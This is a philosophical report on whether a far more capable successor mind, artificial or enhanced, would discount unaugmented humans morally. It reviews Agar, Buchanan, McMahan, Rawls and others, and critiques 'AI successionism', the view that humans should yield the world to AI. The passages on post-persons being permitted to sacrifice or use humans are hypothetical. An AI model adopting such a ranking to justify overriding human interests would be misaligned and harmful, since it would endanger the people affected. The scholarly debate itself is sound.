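# Whether a far more capable successor would regard unaugmented humans as lacking morally relevant experience

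## The question and the terms it needs

Future minds may far exceed present human minds in memory, speed and reasoning. Such a mind could be an artificial system, or it could develop from a human being through technological enhancement. In this report, a successor is a mind of either kind, and an unaugmented human is a human with the mental capacities people have today, without enhancement. Several writers have suggested that a successor would see unaugmented humans much as humans see insects. In the starkest version, the successor looks at a human's tiny memory and slow brain and concludes that there is no person there, and so nothing whose pain or death matters for its own sake.

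The idea is part of the dispute in moral philosophy over which beings count morally and how much. Some early statements of it come from futurists, though, and the details of their comparisons matter.

### Early statements

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book-length study of what extraterrestrial minds might be like, compared minds by a figure he named the Sentience Quotient:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

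Here I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms, so each point on the scale is a factor of ten. Humans sit near 10 in the book and trees near 0. Freitas guessed that every ten points or so might bring a new kind of awareness. On his account, when two species that far apart meet, the one with the higher kind of awareness has a limited right to exploit the other and a duty to look after it as a trustee, while the lower species has a duty to submit. Freitas also named the electronic computer as a possible "successor sentience" to humanity and calculated a quotient of 23 for a machine made of superconducting switches. Compared with minds even higher on the scale, he thought, humans might resemble an amoeba creeping over a form at the front desk of a galactic library.

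*Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984), the first published account of the scale, raised the human value to 13. A neuron weighs about a tenth of a microgram and handles a thousand bits per second or somewhat more, or about ten trillion (10^13) bits per second per kilogram. The superconducting machine stayed at 23, and the Venus flytrap got about 1. The gap between the machine and humans would therefore be roughly as large as the gap between humans and a flytrap, which puts humans in a worse position than the insect comparison suggests. But insects, including honeybees, and mammals all fall within a few points of the human value, so a large gap on this scale cannot be why people discount bees.

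In *Xenology*, Freitas based the ethics on which kind of awareness has actually emerged, not on the number. In his view, conscious visitors who reached Earth ten million years ago would have been allowed to use the planet for their own purposes, within the limits of trusteeship, but that permission ended once human consciousness appeared.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, or after a few thousand years it will resemble a repeating tape loop. He asked, but did not answer, what fellow-feeling a mind that has grown great enough could have, looking back, with the soul it started as. In a passage from *Homo Deus* quoted in the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wonders whether people have begun to care about lower life forms because they are about to become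 one, and whether they ought to value superhuman programs above humans.

None of these passages describes a successor that regards unaugmented humans as having no morally relevant experience at all. Freitas counted humans as conscious and gave them a trustee, and Harari asked about valuing programs more than humans, which leaves humans with some value.

### The argument in premises

Stripped of aliens and libraries, the reasoning goes like this:

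1. Moral status, meaning how much a being counts morally compared with others, rests on mental capacities such as reasoning, self-awareness or feeling.
2. These capacities come in degrees.
3. A successor exceeds unaugmented humans in these capacities as far as humans exceed some animal they discount, an ant for instance.
4. The successor applies to humans the rule that humans apply to that animal.
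5. Therefore the successor discounts humans.

Someone who grounds human worth in a soul, or in membership of the human species, will reject the opening premise and can ignore the rest. For everyone else, the answer depends largely on which capacity is being compared. A successor could easily exceed humans in memory and speed by as much as humans exceed ants, but it is less obvious that the two would differ as much in the ways that matter. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. If he is right, a successor that was only a faster human might not stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, distinguishes having much more of a capacity that already matters from having a new capacity that humans cannot conceive.

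Whether the argument works depends on which rule humans apply to the ant. If the rule is that a being without reason counts for little, a successor that applied it faithfully would not discount humans at all, because humans have reason and keep it however clever their neighbours become. If the rule is that a being counts for little when it falls far below whoever is judging, the successor would discount humans, but few people would give that as their reason for swatting flies. A rule that weighs each being in proportion to its capacities would also discount humans, but it has the odd result that clever people count for more than dull ones. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to look for a rule under which extra capacity stops mattering at some point. Such a rule could also protect humans from being discounted by the successor. It would exclude the possibility of post-persons,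 the name some philosophers give to beings whose moral status exceeds a person's.

A demand for consistency makes the step from the ant to the human tempting. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses it as a premise in an argument about machines: any difference in the moral consideration two entities deserve must be grounded in some relevant difference between them. Humans who discount ants because of a gap in mental capacity cannot object to the same treatment merely because they are now at the lower end. They can object that the gap is not relevant, or not of the same kind. A bigger memory, for example, is a difference between two minds, but the premise does not show that it matters to how either should be treated.

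### Experience, standing and personhood

The conclusion that the successor "discounts" humans is vague, and making it precise takes a handful of terms that ordinary speech runs together.

*Experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be in a state. Biting into a lemon feels like something to the person doing it. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but hardly anyone thinks it feels like anything to be a smoke alarm.

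*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw presumably has this capacity. A being that saw colours but found them neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and had no other experiences, would have experience without sentience. Freitas's quotient measures data processed per kilogram, not experience or sentience, so a chip could score very high on it and feel nothing.

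*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) adopts Allen Buchanan's distinction between moral standing and moral status. A being has *moral standing* if it counts morally in its own right. Kicking a cat wrongs the cat itself, whereas slashing a car's tyres wrongs only the owner. *Moral status* is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another. If a firefighter can save either a child or a cat from a burning house, most people approve of saving the child, but they don't conclude that the cat lacks moral standing.

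A *person* is a being with the capacities that, on a common view, ground full moral status. Philosophers disagree about what these capacities are. On the Kantian account, which Buchanan works with, a person is a being capable of practical reason, one that can answer for its actions and hold others to account. A neighbour who borrows a ladder and promises to return it on Sunday is a person in this sense, since the lender can reasonably blame her if she keeps it. The Lockean account is based on self-awareness over time. *Humanism for personhood*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), quotes John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times". A patient who dreads next Tuesday's operation, knowing that she is the one who will wake up sore, fits this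 definition.

A being can satisfy one account of personhood but not another. Agar imagines cybernetic changes that give a sheep the mental powers of a human, and notes that the changes needed to make it a Kantian person may differ from those needed to make it a Lockean one. We can imagine a sheep that remembers last winter and worries about the next, but doesn't understand what a promise is.

A being can also have experience without being a person. A newborn baby feels cold and hunger long before it can keep a promise or dread a future event. A successor with an exacting standard for personhood could therefore find that no human meets it without learning whether humans feel anything. Schwitzgebel does assume that an AI system that entirely lacks conscious experience falls far short of being a person. If that holds for minds generally, a successor that found no experience in humans would have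 grounds for concluding that they are not persons either.

### Three conclusions that sound alike

"It finds no person there" can therefore express any of three claims about unaugmented humans. The *denial claim* is that they have no experience at all. The *exclusion claim* is that they have experience, but it has no moral weight. The *ranking claim* is that their experience has moral weight, but less than the successor's.

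Suppose a successor is demolishing an old building, and a man is trapped inside with his leg under a beam. Stopping to free him would cause a short delay. If the successor accepts the denial claim, it takes his screams for mere noise and believes there is no pain to prevent. If it accepts the exclusion claim, it knows that his leg hurts but doesn't see this as a reason to stop. If it accepts the ranking claim, it sees his pain as a reason to stop, but gives that pain reduced weight against its own delay. It may well free him, because a crushed leg can outweigh a short delay even after a large reduction.

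The five steps above support the ranking claim at most, since they show only that a being with less of what matters counts for less. To conclude that the being does not count at all, the argument needs a cut-off, either a level of capacity or a distance beneath the judging mind, past which a being's experience has exactly zero weight. The difference between a very small weight and none is easy to underrate. If weights add up and a human interest counts for a millionth of a comparable successor interest, then that interest, held by eight billion people, counts for as much as eight thousand of the successor's, whereas with zero weight it would count for nothing however many people held it.

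People often act as though a cut-off of this kind applied to ants. Defending one is harder because, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, many philosophers think some kind of consciousness is enough by itself to give an entity moral rights. The exclusion claim contradicts this view, since it accepts that an entity has experience but denies that the experience gives it moral rights.

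The conclusion that a human "has no experience" needs a different kind of premise, that experience consists in, or depends on, something humans lack and the successor has. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky came near to supplying one in remarks that the Academy of Achievement published. "We're not very conscious to begin with," he said, and he described consciousness as about twenty things a mind does when it gets into trouble, all of them dependent on records that some parts of the brain keep of what others did in the last two or three minutes. A successor with a complete record of its own workings might decide that what humans have is too limited to count as consciousness. But a being that is "not very conscious" is still conscious to some degree, so Minsky's premise would need a cut-off to yield the denial claim. It also assumes that consciousness comes in degrees, and Schwitzgebel's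 review lists whether it does among the things nobody yet knows.

The denial claim, unlike the others, is a claim of fact. No change in moral theory could make it true, and a person with a toothache seems to have fairly good evidence that it is false. The toothache is not evidence against the exclusion and ranking claims, because they concern how much the pain matters morally.

### What it would judge, whether it would be right, and what it would do

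Even if a successor were certain to reach one of these verdicts, it would remain open whether the verdict was correct and how the successor would behave. Writers on the subject often fail to separate these questions. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of "AI successionists" as people who regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir. They argue that because AIs could become "our moral superiors", it is wrong to hold them down, and humans should hand the world over even if this leads to human extinction. "Moral superior" might mean a better judge of right and wrong, or a being whose interests count for more. A magistrate may reason better about right and wrong than the shoplifter in front of her, but that does not make her life worth more than his. On either meaning, the case for accepting extinction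 needs a further argument about what superiors may take. Torres also complains that the label hides how many people want the biological species to be replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. In that case, the successor doing the judging would once have been an unaugmented human.

Predicting a verdict is mostly psychology, and people can confidently predict a verdict they think is false. *Talk to the Animals* reports Harari's view that the rise of agriculture and its religions lowered the value people placed on animals, and also on slaves, serfs and commoners. An observer who knew such a society could have predicted what a landowner would say about his serfs, but that prediction would not have been evidence about the serfs themselves.

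Agar thinks the successor's case is different. He argues that humans should in principle defer to sincere cognitively enhanced beings about moral status, as a moderately talented mathematics student defers to someone plainly better. It still seems absurd to Agar that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it on the authority of others. If he is right about deference, whether higher moral statuses exist becomes a question of whether sufficiently superior minds would recognise them, so a prediction of their judgement is evidence about moral status. This inference depends on moral insight growing with cognitive power. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) explicitly declines to assume any correlation between intelligence, sentience and morality.

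A mind may rank humans low and still treat them well. Van Belle's list of eight principles that such a superintelligence might hold shows that the two are compatible. A gradualist principle gives beings of lower sentience fewer privileges and resources. A precautionary one extends protection to beings whose sentience is low or unknown. A third, called "recurprocity", has the superintelligence treat its inferiors roughly as it hopes its own successor will treat it. Van Belle has high confidence in all three but concedes that there is no empirical evidence for any of them, so the list is best read as a set of possibilities.

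A successor could treat humans harshly without ever considering whether their experience matters morally, as a road crew can flatten an anthill without holding any opinion about ants. *Superhuman after all*, a review of *Homo Deus* in The Long and Short, takes Harari to conclude that ordinary humans will fare no better under superior beings than animals now fare under humans. That could come true without the successor making any moral judgement. Agar observes that a being of lower status might notice that its own kind suffers more often than another kind does, and never grasp why. Humans living beside a successor could likewise know how it treated them but be unable to tell, from the treatment alone, whether it had judged their moral status or never thought about it.

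## The view that far more capable minds would rank humans below themselves

In *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), Alexander Pope imagined superior beings who watch Isaac Newton explain the laws of nature, admire him, and show him off as people show off an ape. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed the common belief that it can be right to sacrifice an animal for the benefit of others, but never right to sacrifice a person. He noted that the rule about persons could forbid sacrificing them for anyone's sake, or only for the sake of beings on the same level. Under the second reading, the rule would not protect persons from being sacrificed for beings that stood above them as they stand above animals. People have not had to choose between the readings because they have not met such beings.

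Agar argues that beings of this kind are possible, that enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce them, and that their higher status would be genuine. If he is right, a successor that ranked humans below itself might be correct.

### Whether there is room above the person

On Buchanan's account, any being with the capacity for practical reason has the status of a person, and reasoning better does not raise that status. Wealth, by contrast, is scalar, since each extra coin makes its owner a little richer. A successor that reasoned far better than humans would then have the same status as any other person.

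Agar accepts that personhood is a threshold and uses the philosopher Thomas Douglas's taxonomy to distinguish two kinds. Above a *strong threshold*, no improvement in the relevant capacities raises status. Above a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements don't raise status, but very large ones may.

His example of a weak threshold is a Spanish school that uses a placement test to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal, since one may have barely placed above the introductory class while the other narrowly missed the advanced one. The school still teaches them together, though a bigger difference would have put them in separate classes. If personhood works like this, the equality of all human persons shows only that the differences among humans are moderate.

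But the school also has a top class. An advanced student can keep improving until she writes novels in Spanish, and the school has no higher class for her. Any school with a finite number of classes has a strong threshold at the top. The example shows that weak thresholds are ordinary, but it doesn't settle whether persons are like the intermediate students or the advanced ones.

Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn*, asks whether Agar has simply stipulated a weak threshold where Buchanan had a strong one. He compares personhood, as Buchanan sees it, to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights on the road. Neiders argues that Agar can be right only if a large improvement could turn the abilities that define personhood into something different in kind, or if some capacity unrelated to personhood can raise moral status. Some definitions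 of a person make the first option look doubtful. For example, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person is a being that can have desires about its own desires, and getting better at this doesn't seem to turn anyone into another kind of being.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, takes an objection to strong thresholds from the philosopher Stan Husi. If status depends on rationality, a person who loses a certain amount of rationality sees their status collapse, yet gaining the same amount, or a thousand times as much, supposedly changes nothing. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a compelling justification and doubts that it has one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a view on which crossing a threshold brings only a moderate change, and large differences in status depend on how far apart two beings are. On that view, no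 principled position can make all persons equal and also place them above other animals. This is a problem for people who want a threshold to protect them from being ranked below a successor while still ranking sheep below them. It doesn't help Agar much either, because he also wants to keep the equality of human persons.

### A status that those below it cannot describe

Buchanan's other challenge is to say what a higher status would consist in. A successor might read and remember all twenty volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in a few minutes, but it is hard to see why that would make its death worse than anyone else's. Sometimes we can't imagine something because it is impossible. Greater intelligence would not help anyone imagine a proof that the square root of 2 is a ratio of whole numbers, for example, because the claim is false.

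Agar has another explanation for why humans fail to describe a status above their own. If a cognitive capacity confers the status, beings without that capacity will typically be unable to understand it properly, because understanding it would mean being able to exercise it. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal arithmetic. Someone who really understands the proof can write out its key steps, perhaps slowly, and not just repeat the conclusion. Similarly, a human who truly grasped the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could already do some of it, so she would be a post-person herself, even if the others found her slow. Humans should therefore expect to be unable to describe a higher status, but Agar admits that their failure to describe one is equally compatible with there being none.

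Understanding an ability may depend less on having it than Agar supposes. A person who cannot sing in tune can still explain what perfect pitch is. Some philosophers have also proposed capacities that might raise a being above persons.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed human ones by more than human capacities exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvement. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged when simpler capacities found in animals improved together, so further improvement might also produce something new. McMahan offers two candidates for what that could be.

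The first is libertarian free will, which cannot exist if prior causes determine every choice. Many people have thought that free will places humans above animals. If they are right about its importance, but humans lack it and supra-persons have it, then supra-persons would rank above humans by the same standard. But many philosophers regard this kind of free will as incoherent, and if they are right, no successor could have it.

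McMahan's second candidate is the ability to experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He suggests that this ability would serve moral agency better than empathy does. It probably would, but being a better moral agent does not by itself make a being count for more morally. McMahan concedes that his speculations about supra-persons "prove nothing".

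### From three statuses to a fourth

Agar's positive evidence for a higher status is an induction, and it starts from the claim that practical reason has no ceiling. Knowledge of English has one, at least in principle, because nobody could know more English than its whole community of speakers knows. Mathematics has no such limit. Practical reason draws on memory, abstraction and logic, and Agar thinks it resembles mathematics in this respect. That leaves an unlimited range of possible improvement above the human level. Somewhere in that range, cognitively superior minds would recognise a higher moral status, or else they would recognise none anywhere. (Agar puts the choice in terms of what such minds would recognise because he thinks humans should defer to them.)

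To decide between these hypotheses, Agar looks at the three moral statuses already known. Rocks have zero status. Sentient non-persons, such as sheep and toads, count in their own right but less than persons, who have the third status. It would therefore be wrong to save a rock from a burning building and leave a cat inside. Since these three statuses lie within the range of minds that humans know directly, Agar thinks the endless range above probably contains others. He compares his reasoning to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which generalizes from one inhabited planet to billions that nobody has examined, and says his induction is stronger because it starts from three cases.

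The list has only three members, and the rock is a doubtful one. Agar gives it a status of zero, rather than no status, because a choice between saving a person and saving a rock makes sense, whereas a choice between saving a person and saving the concept of roundness does not. Readers who think that a thing that doesn't count morally has no status will be left with two cases.

A more serious problem is that, in each case, the higher being has a capacity the lower one lacks altogether, rather than more of a capacity they share. The capacity to feel sets sheep above rocks, and the capacity to answer for their actions sets persons above sheep. If the pattern continues, it supports a higher status for a being with a new kind of capacity, as McMahan suggests. It gives little reason to expect a higher status for a successor that only remembers more and reasons faster.

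The unlimited range of capability also gives this view less support than it seems to. The law gives small children, teenagers and adults different powers to make contracts. Age has no fixed upper limit, but someone who lived to be nine hundred would still be an adult. An open-ended scale can therefore have three statuses and no fourth. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life at least know that other planets exist and can point telescopes at some of them, but nobody has a comparable way of inspecting minds above the human range.

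McMahan considers the view that a single threshold would put humans level with supra-persons and leave every animal below, and finds it "too congenial to be true". It is reasonable to suspect that humans have drawn the line where it suits them, but the same suspicion would apply equally to a successor that concluded that a moral threshold separated it from humans.

### How much more a successor might count

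If persons are already inviolable, it is unclear what stronger protection a post-person could have. McMahan replies that hardly anyone believes persons are strictly inviolable. Most people accept that killing one innocent person could be permissible if it were the only way to prevent the killing of a very large number of others. He also thinks they are right to reject absolute prohibitions. If torture is absolutely forbidden, then the mildest act that counts as torture is forbidden even to prevent a catastrophe, while a barely milder act that falls just outside the definition may be allowed. McMahan argues that so much cannot depend on so small a difference. In his view, people actually believe that anyone can be sacrificed for a strong enough reason, and that the reason has to be far stronger for a human than for an animal.

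Inviolability then comes in degrees, and some beings could have more of it than humans do. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this saves roughly 1,000 others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or even 900, would also justify killing that person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

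On these figures a supra-person counts for somewhere between slightly more than one human and about two, a far smaller gap than the one between how people treat humans and how they treat ants. The example also doesn't isolate status, because McMahan stipulates that supra-persons have a greater capacity for well-being and live longer, so each would lose more by dying. Someone who thinks that all persons have the same status could accept the lower number for that reason alone, much as a doctor with one dose of medicine might give it to the patient with more years ahead.

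McMahan proposes a second threshold rather than protection that rises in proportion to ability. All supra-persons above it would perhaps be equal to one another, while all ordinary persons below it would be equal to one another and still well above animals. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, lists the philosopher David DeGrazia among those who discuss a higher threshold as a possibility. The discussion concerns what DeGrazia calls the Respect Model, which gives sentient animals some status and persons a higher one because persons can reason practically and hold each other to account.

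The case for a second threshold of moral status starts from the fact that accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable for biting a visitor, and a five-year-old is somewhat more accountable for hitting a classmate. Adults don't regard either as a full moral agent, because both fall so far short. A successor that almost never suffered from weakness of will, never favoured its own side unfairly, and reasoned as well in a crisis as at leisure could view humans as haphazard moral agents and draw the line above them. If a large enough difference in degree justifies ranking humans above dogs, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify ranking the successor above humans. To avoid this conclusion, DeGrazia prefers to abandon levels of status and treat beings differently only where their interests and capacities call for it.

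Terrill goes further and argues that the Respect Model commits its supporters to a higher threshold for post-persons. If full moral status is the highest status and post-persons stand higher than humans, then post-persons have full status and humans drop to partial status. But Terrill defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than humans, so the argument depends largely on that definition. Somebody who denies that radical enhancement raises status can deny that radically enhanced beings are post-persons. It is also strange that humans would lose status when better reasoners arrive, even though their own ability to reason has not changed.

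In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) argues that what people accept as practical reasoning depends on what they take to be normal ability. Adults deny that small children are persons in the full sense, although children can reason a little and give reasons for what they do. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might likewise see humans as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Creatures that communicated through direct neural links might struggle to hear human speech as making moral claims at all. A successor could then sincerely conclude that no humans are persons. But the comparison with children is less alarming than it sounds, because adults who think a four-year-old can't answer for her actions do not conclude that they may experiment on her.

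*Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might come to count for more than a human. In the quantitative one, the being has much greater happiness, rationality or ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. Ordinary egalitarianism is an obstacle to this view, because people don't usually think that someone with intense joys and sorrows deserves more consideration than someone with an even temper. To overcome that obstacle, the being would need so much more of the relevant quality that it differed from humans in kind, or enough more that its interests carried greater weight in practice despite formally equal status.

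The second route to this view is through a qualitative difference between minds. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but cannot follow an ethical norm or understand cryptocurrency. Humans may likewise lack some further property, Z, that they can no more conceive of than the turtle can conceive of ethics. Anyone who thinks that moral standing depends on a single thing, such as pleasure, can deny that Z matters. Pluralists, who think it depends on several things, have no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

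The third route doesn't require superior abilities. An AI person might split into a hundred copies and later merge them, and there may be no right answer to whether it counts as one person or a hundred while it is divided. If it sometimes counts as more than one, its interests could outweigh a human neighbour's in every conflict, even though her moral status hasn't changed.

### What humans could lose

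Agar sets aside stories in which superior beings enslave humanity. He assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserve, and argues that even this would be bad for them.

Some of the losses would come in what he calls *supreme emergencies*, when sacrificing someone is the only way to prevent enormous harm. His example is sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to keep its reactor from destroying the local town. If both kinds of being were available, ordinary persons would be more likely to be sacrificed. But such emergencies are rare, and humans might feel that their superiors' scientific progress was adequate compensation.

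Agar worries more about *supreme opportunities*, when sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. These arise all the time. People eat animals because they like the taste and infect monkeys to learn about human diseases. They insist on limiting the suffering but still allow it. They don't treat other humans this way, and rules on medical research protect human subjects even when looser rules might bring great benefits.

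Nozick's two readings give different answers on whether persons would still be protected from being sacrificed for benefits once post-persons exist. If persons have this protection because they are capable of practical reason, they would keep it, since they would still have that capacity. If they have it because nothing ranks above them, they would lose it. Agar favours the second explanation. He says that in the cases people know about, higher beings may use lower ones. For example, he considers it fine to feed carrots to rabbits and acceptable to experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases.

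These cases do not support one explanation over the other. Carrots and monkeys have no capacity for practical reason, or not enough of it, so the explanation that bases protection on practical reason also predicts that people may use them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a being that has practical reason and is also outranked, and no one has observed such a being. Agar's conclusion about opportunities therefore goes well beyond his evidence, even if post-persons are possible.

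If Agar is nevertheless right, post-persons could find humans useful. Researchers use monkeys because they are closely related to humans, and humans would be closely related to post-persons who had developed from them. Agar also cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will turn all the matter in the universe into a medium for thought, which would include human brains and bodies. He doesn't expect humans to be fairly compensated. Monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a monkey with Parkinson's ahead of a human patient on a waiting list. Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that if the gap in status were small, it might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that the gaps between known statuses make large differences to treatment, and compares them to the gap between introductory and intermediate Spanish classes.

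Agar therefore concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong. Their great needs would take precedence over human needs, and nobody is obliged to create beings with such needs. He compares the case to climate change, where a moderate probability of very bad consequences is enough to justify prevention.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. He says humans would suffer a kind of meta-harm, in that they would become easier to harm permissibly. Agar infers from the fate of monkeys that nothing would compensate humans for this. Douglas objects that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. The proper comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only in justified ways,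 and it is much less clear that animals in that world would be worse off than if humans did not exist. That depends on how much compensation morality requires humans to give the animals they harm, which Agar does not discuss.

Even an uncompensated harm might be outweighed. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, imagines a godlike observer of a world that contains all the present animals but no persons. Creating persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that the observer ought to leave the world as it is. If that is right, the lives of post-persons could also count in favour of creating them. The case is stronger if post-persons come about through the enhancement of existing people, since those people might benefit. Douglas adds that unenhanced humans might lose some immunity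 to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse.

Neither reply offers much comfort to people who remain unaugmented. Whether it was right to create a successor is a separate question from how much humans would count once it existed, and Douglas largely leaves Agar's view on the second question intact. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), another of the five replies that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed with Agar's article, grants Agar's claim about status and disputes only that the consequences would be so bad. Sparrow praises Agar's inductive argument but thinks Agar understates the danger, because humans abuse animals far beyond anything morality allows, and post-persons might treat humans no better.

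The other two replies do contest the possibility of a higher status. One objection is that "moral status" is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that people find morally relevant. Rocks have zero status because nothing anyone does to them can hurt them. To show that a successor has a higher status than a human, one would have to identify something it can suffer or lose that a human cannot, and showing that it is more intelligent isn't enough. The objection leaves open that such a thing might exist, but it removes the impression that there must be a fourth status above the third.

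### Whether enhancement could lower status

If moral status depends on what can happen to a being, greater powers might lower that being's status, as Gray argues. In his view, radically enhanced beings will probably be able to control their mental states directly, while unenhanced humans have only indirect means such as a long walk or a glass of wine. He points to existing techniques such as deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat disorders including Parkinson's disease, and optogenetics, in which light switches genetically altered neurons on or off. He expects later versions of these techniques to let people turn down fear, boredom and pain at will.

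Gray then describes two hospitals that could each supply an organ to a patient who needs one. Only the first gives its donors anaesthetic, so it is plainly better to take the organ from there. An enhanced being resembles a donor at the first hospital because it can block its own pain, so Gray thinks there is more reason to ask it to donate than to ask an ordinary human. He similarly argues that the enhanced should be last to board the lifeboats of a sinking ship, since they can drown without terror or pain and have already experienced more in the years they have lived. He concludes that the more vulnerable a being is to harm, the higher its moral status, which would place humans above their successors.

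The hospital case gives a reason to choose the donor who will suffer less, but a weaker reason to think that this donor counts for less. A patient under anaesthetic feels no pain, and nobody thinks her moral status is lower until she wakes. Gray also allows that the enhanced may have a more valuable inner life than humans, in which case death might be a greater loss for them, whatever they felt while drowning. His argument also applies only to successors that can control their own feelings, and more memory and faster reasoning do not by themselves provide that control.

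Still, Gray shows that the more capable being does not always have the stronger moral claim in a particular conflict. A successor that could switch off its pain might owe a human the last dose of painkiller, even if it ranked higher in every other respect. He also doubts that it would insist on its rank. Greater patience and better control over jealousy and irritation might make it willing to cooperate with humans at their own level, as an adult can enjoy a simple card game with a child.

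### How low the ranking could go

If the induction works and there is a fourth status above persons, humans would still be in the third category, above sheep and toads. Agar holds that even these animals count morally in their own right. If Sparrow's long-lived creatures decided that humans were not persons, humans would have the same status as sheep. In either case, a successor that followed Agar's scheme would accept the ranking claim, that human experience has moral weight but less than its own.

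The ranking claim can have terrible consequences for those ranked lower. Agar holds that laboratory monkeys have moral standing but that it is permissible to kill them for the sake of human patients. Because the monkeys have standing, researchers need a serious purpose and must minimize their suffering. Humans could hope for at least these protections from post-persons who treated them as they deserved.

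To move from ranking humans below itself to the exclusion claim, the successor would have to hold that experience without the higher capacities has no moral weight, so that a cat in a burning building matters no more than a rock. But Agar's list of known statuses places sentient non-persons between rocks and persons, and a successor that removed them would have only the other two statuses to reason from.

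## The view that persons are equal however far some surpass others

Agar's main opponent is Allen Buchanan, who argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that greater abilities would not raise a person's moral status. Buchanan assumes that all beings with the characteristics that make them persons have the same moral status, which he calls the *moral equality assumption*. A gloomy old man who produces nothing therefore has as strong a right to life as a cheerful young surgeon. Since the assumption covers all persons, not just humans, a successor that was a person would have the same status as the old man.

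Technology might strengthen the practical reason or self-awareness that makes a being a person. But in a passage that Agar quotes, Buchanan expects the result to be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

### What better reasoning would and would not change

Buchanan prefers the Kantian view that a being deserves the respect owed to persons because it and others can hold each other accountable, by asking for reasons and giving them. Being better at this doesn't entitle it to more respect. If a barrister and a bricklayer sue each other over a garden wall, the barrister will probably argue better, but the court won't treat damage to her half as worse for that reason.

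Buchanan can accept that a successor might be morally better than humans. He would call such a being more admirable, but not higher in status.

A successor that accepted this view would have to recognise that humans can give reasons and respond to them, which it could learn by dealing with them. Suppose it asks a village to keep boats off a lake for a month while it repairs a dam, and promises to pay the fishermen for their losses. The villagers comply despite the inconvenience, and when the payment is late they remind the successor of its promise. The successor can treat this behaviour as evidence of practical reason without knowing whether the villagers experience anything.

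The successor might object that the firing of the villagers' neurons explains everything they did. But the successor could presumably explain its own reasoning in a similar way, so the explanation alone would not show that the villagers weren't reasoning.

Buchanan is unconvinced that there could be a higher moral status unless someone can describe the threshold for it, and Agar only explains why humans cannot. But Buchanan doesn't claim to have proved that a higher status is impossible, and he warns that our failure to imagine one doesn't make the idea incoherent.

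### Points inside a circle

*The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby, 2024) describes a problem for nearly everyone who thinks humans are equals. If having some rationality gives a being some worth, it is unclear why having more doesn't give it more worth. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls this a "pressure of reason" towards inequality. A good enough explanation could defeat this presumption, but the egalitarian has to provide one.

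The best-known attempt comes from Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*. He asks the reader to consider the points inside a circle of radius 1, which are the points that satisfy

x² + y² < 1

The centre of the unit circle, (0, 0), and a point near its edge, (0.9, 0), are both inside the circle, and neither is more inside it than the other. Rawls calls being inside the circle a *range property*, meaning a property that things have equally if they fall anywhere within a given range.

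According to Rawls, the range property that matters for justice is moral personality. A being has it if it is capable, at least to a minimum degree, of forming a plan for its own life and of having a sense of justice. Rawls sets a minimum but no maximum, so a being cannot become too capable to qualify. The circle is a slightly misleading picture of this, because a point can leave a circle in any direction, which might suggest an upper limit. The numbers greater than 1, which include both 2 and two billion, are a better picture.

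Rawls treats ability above the minimum as a natural asset like any other. People who are exceptionally impartial may properly become judges and receive the benefits of the job, but they don't gain greater basic liberties. By the same reasoning, a successor might have a good claim to run the courts, but it could not demand that its liberty count for more than a human's.

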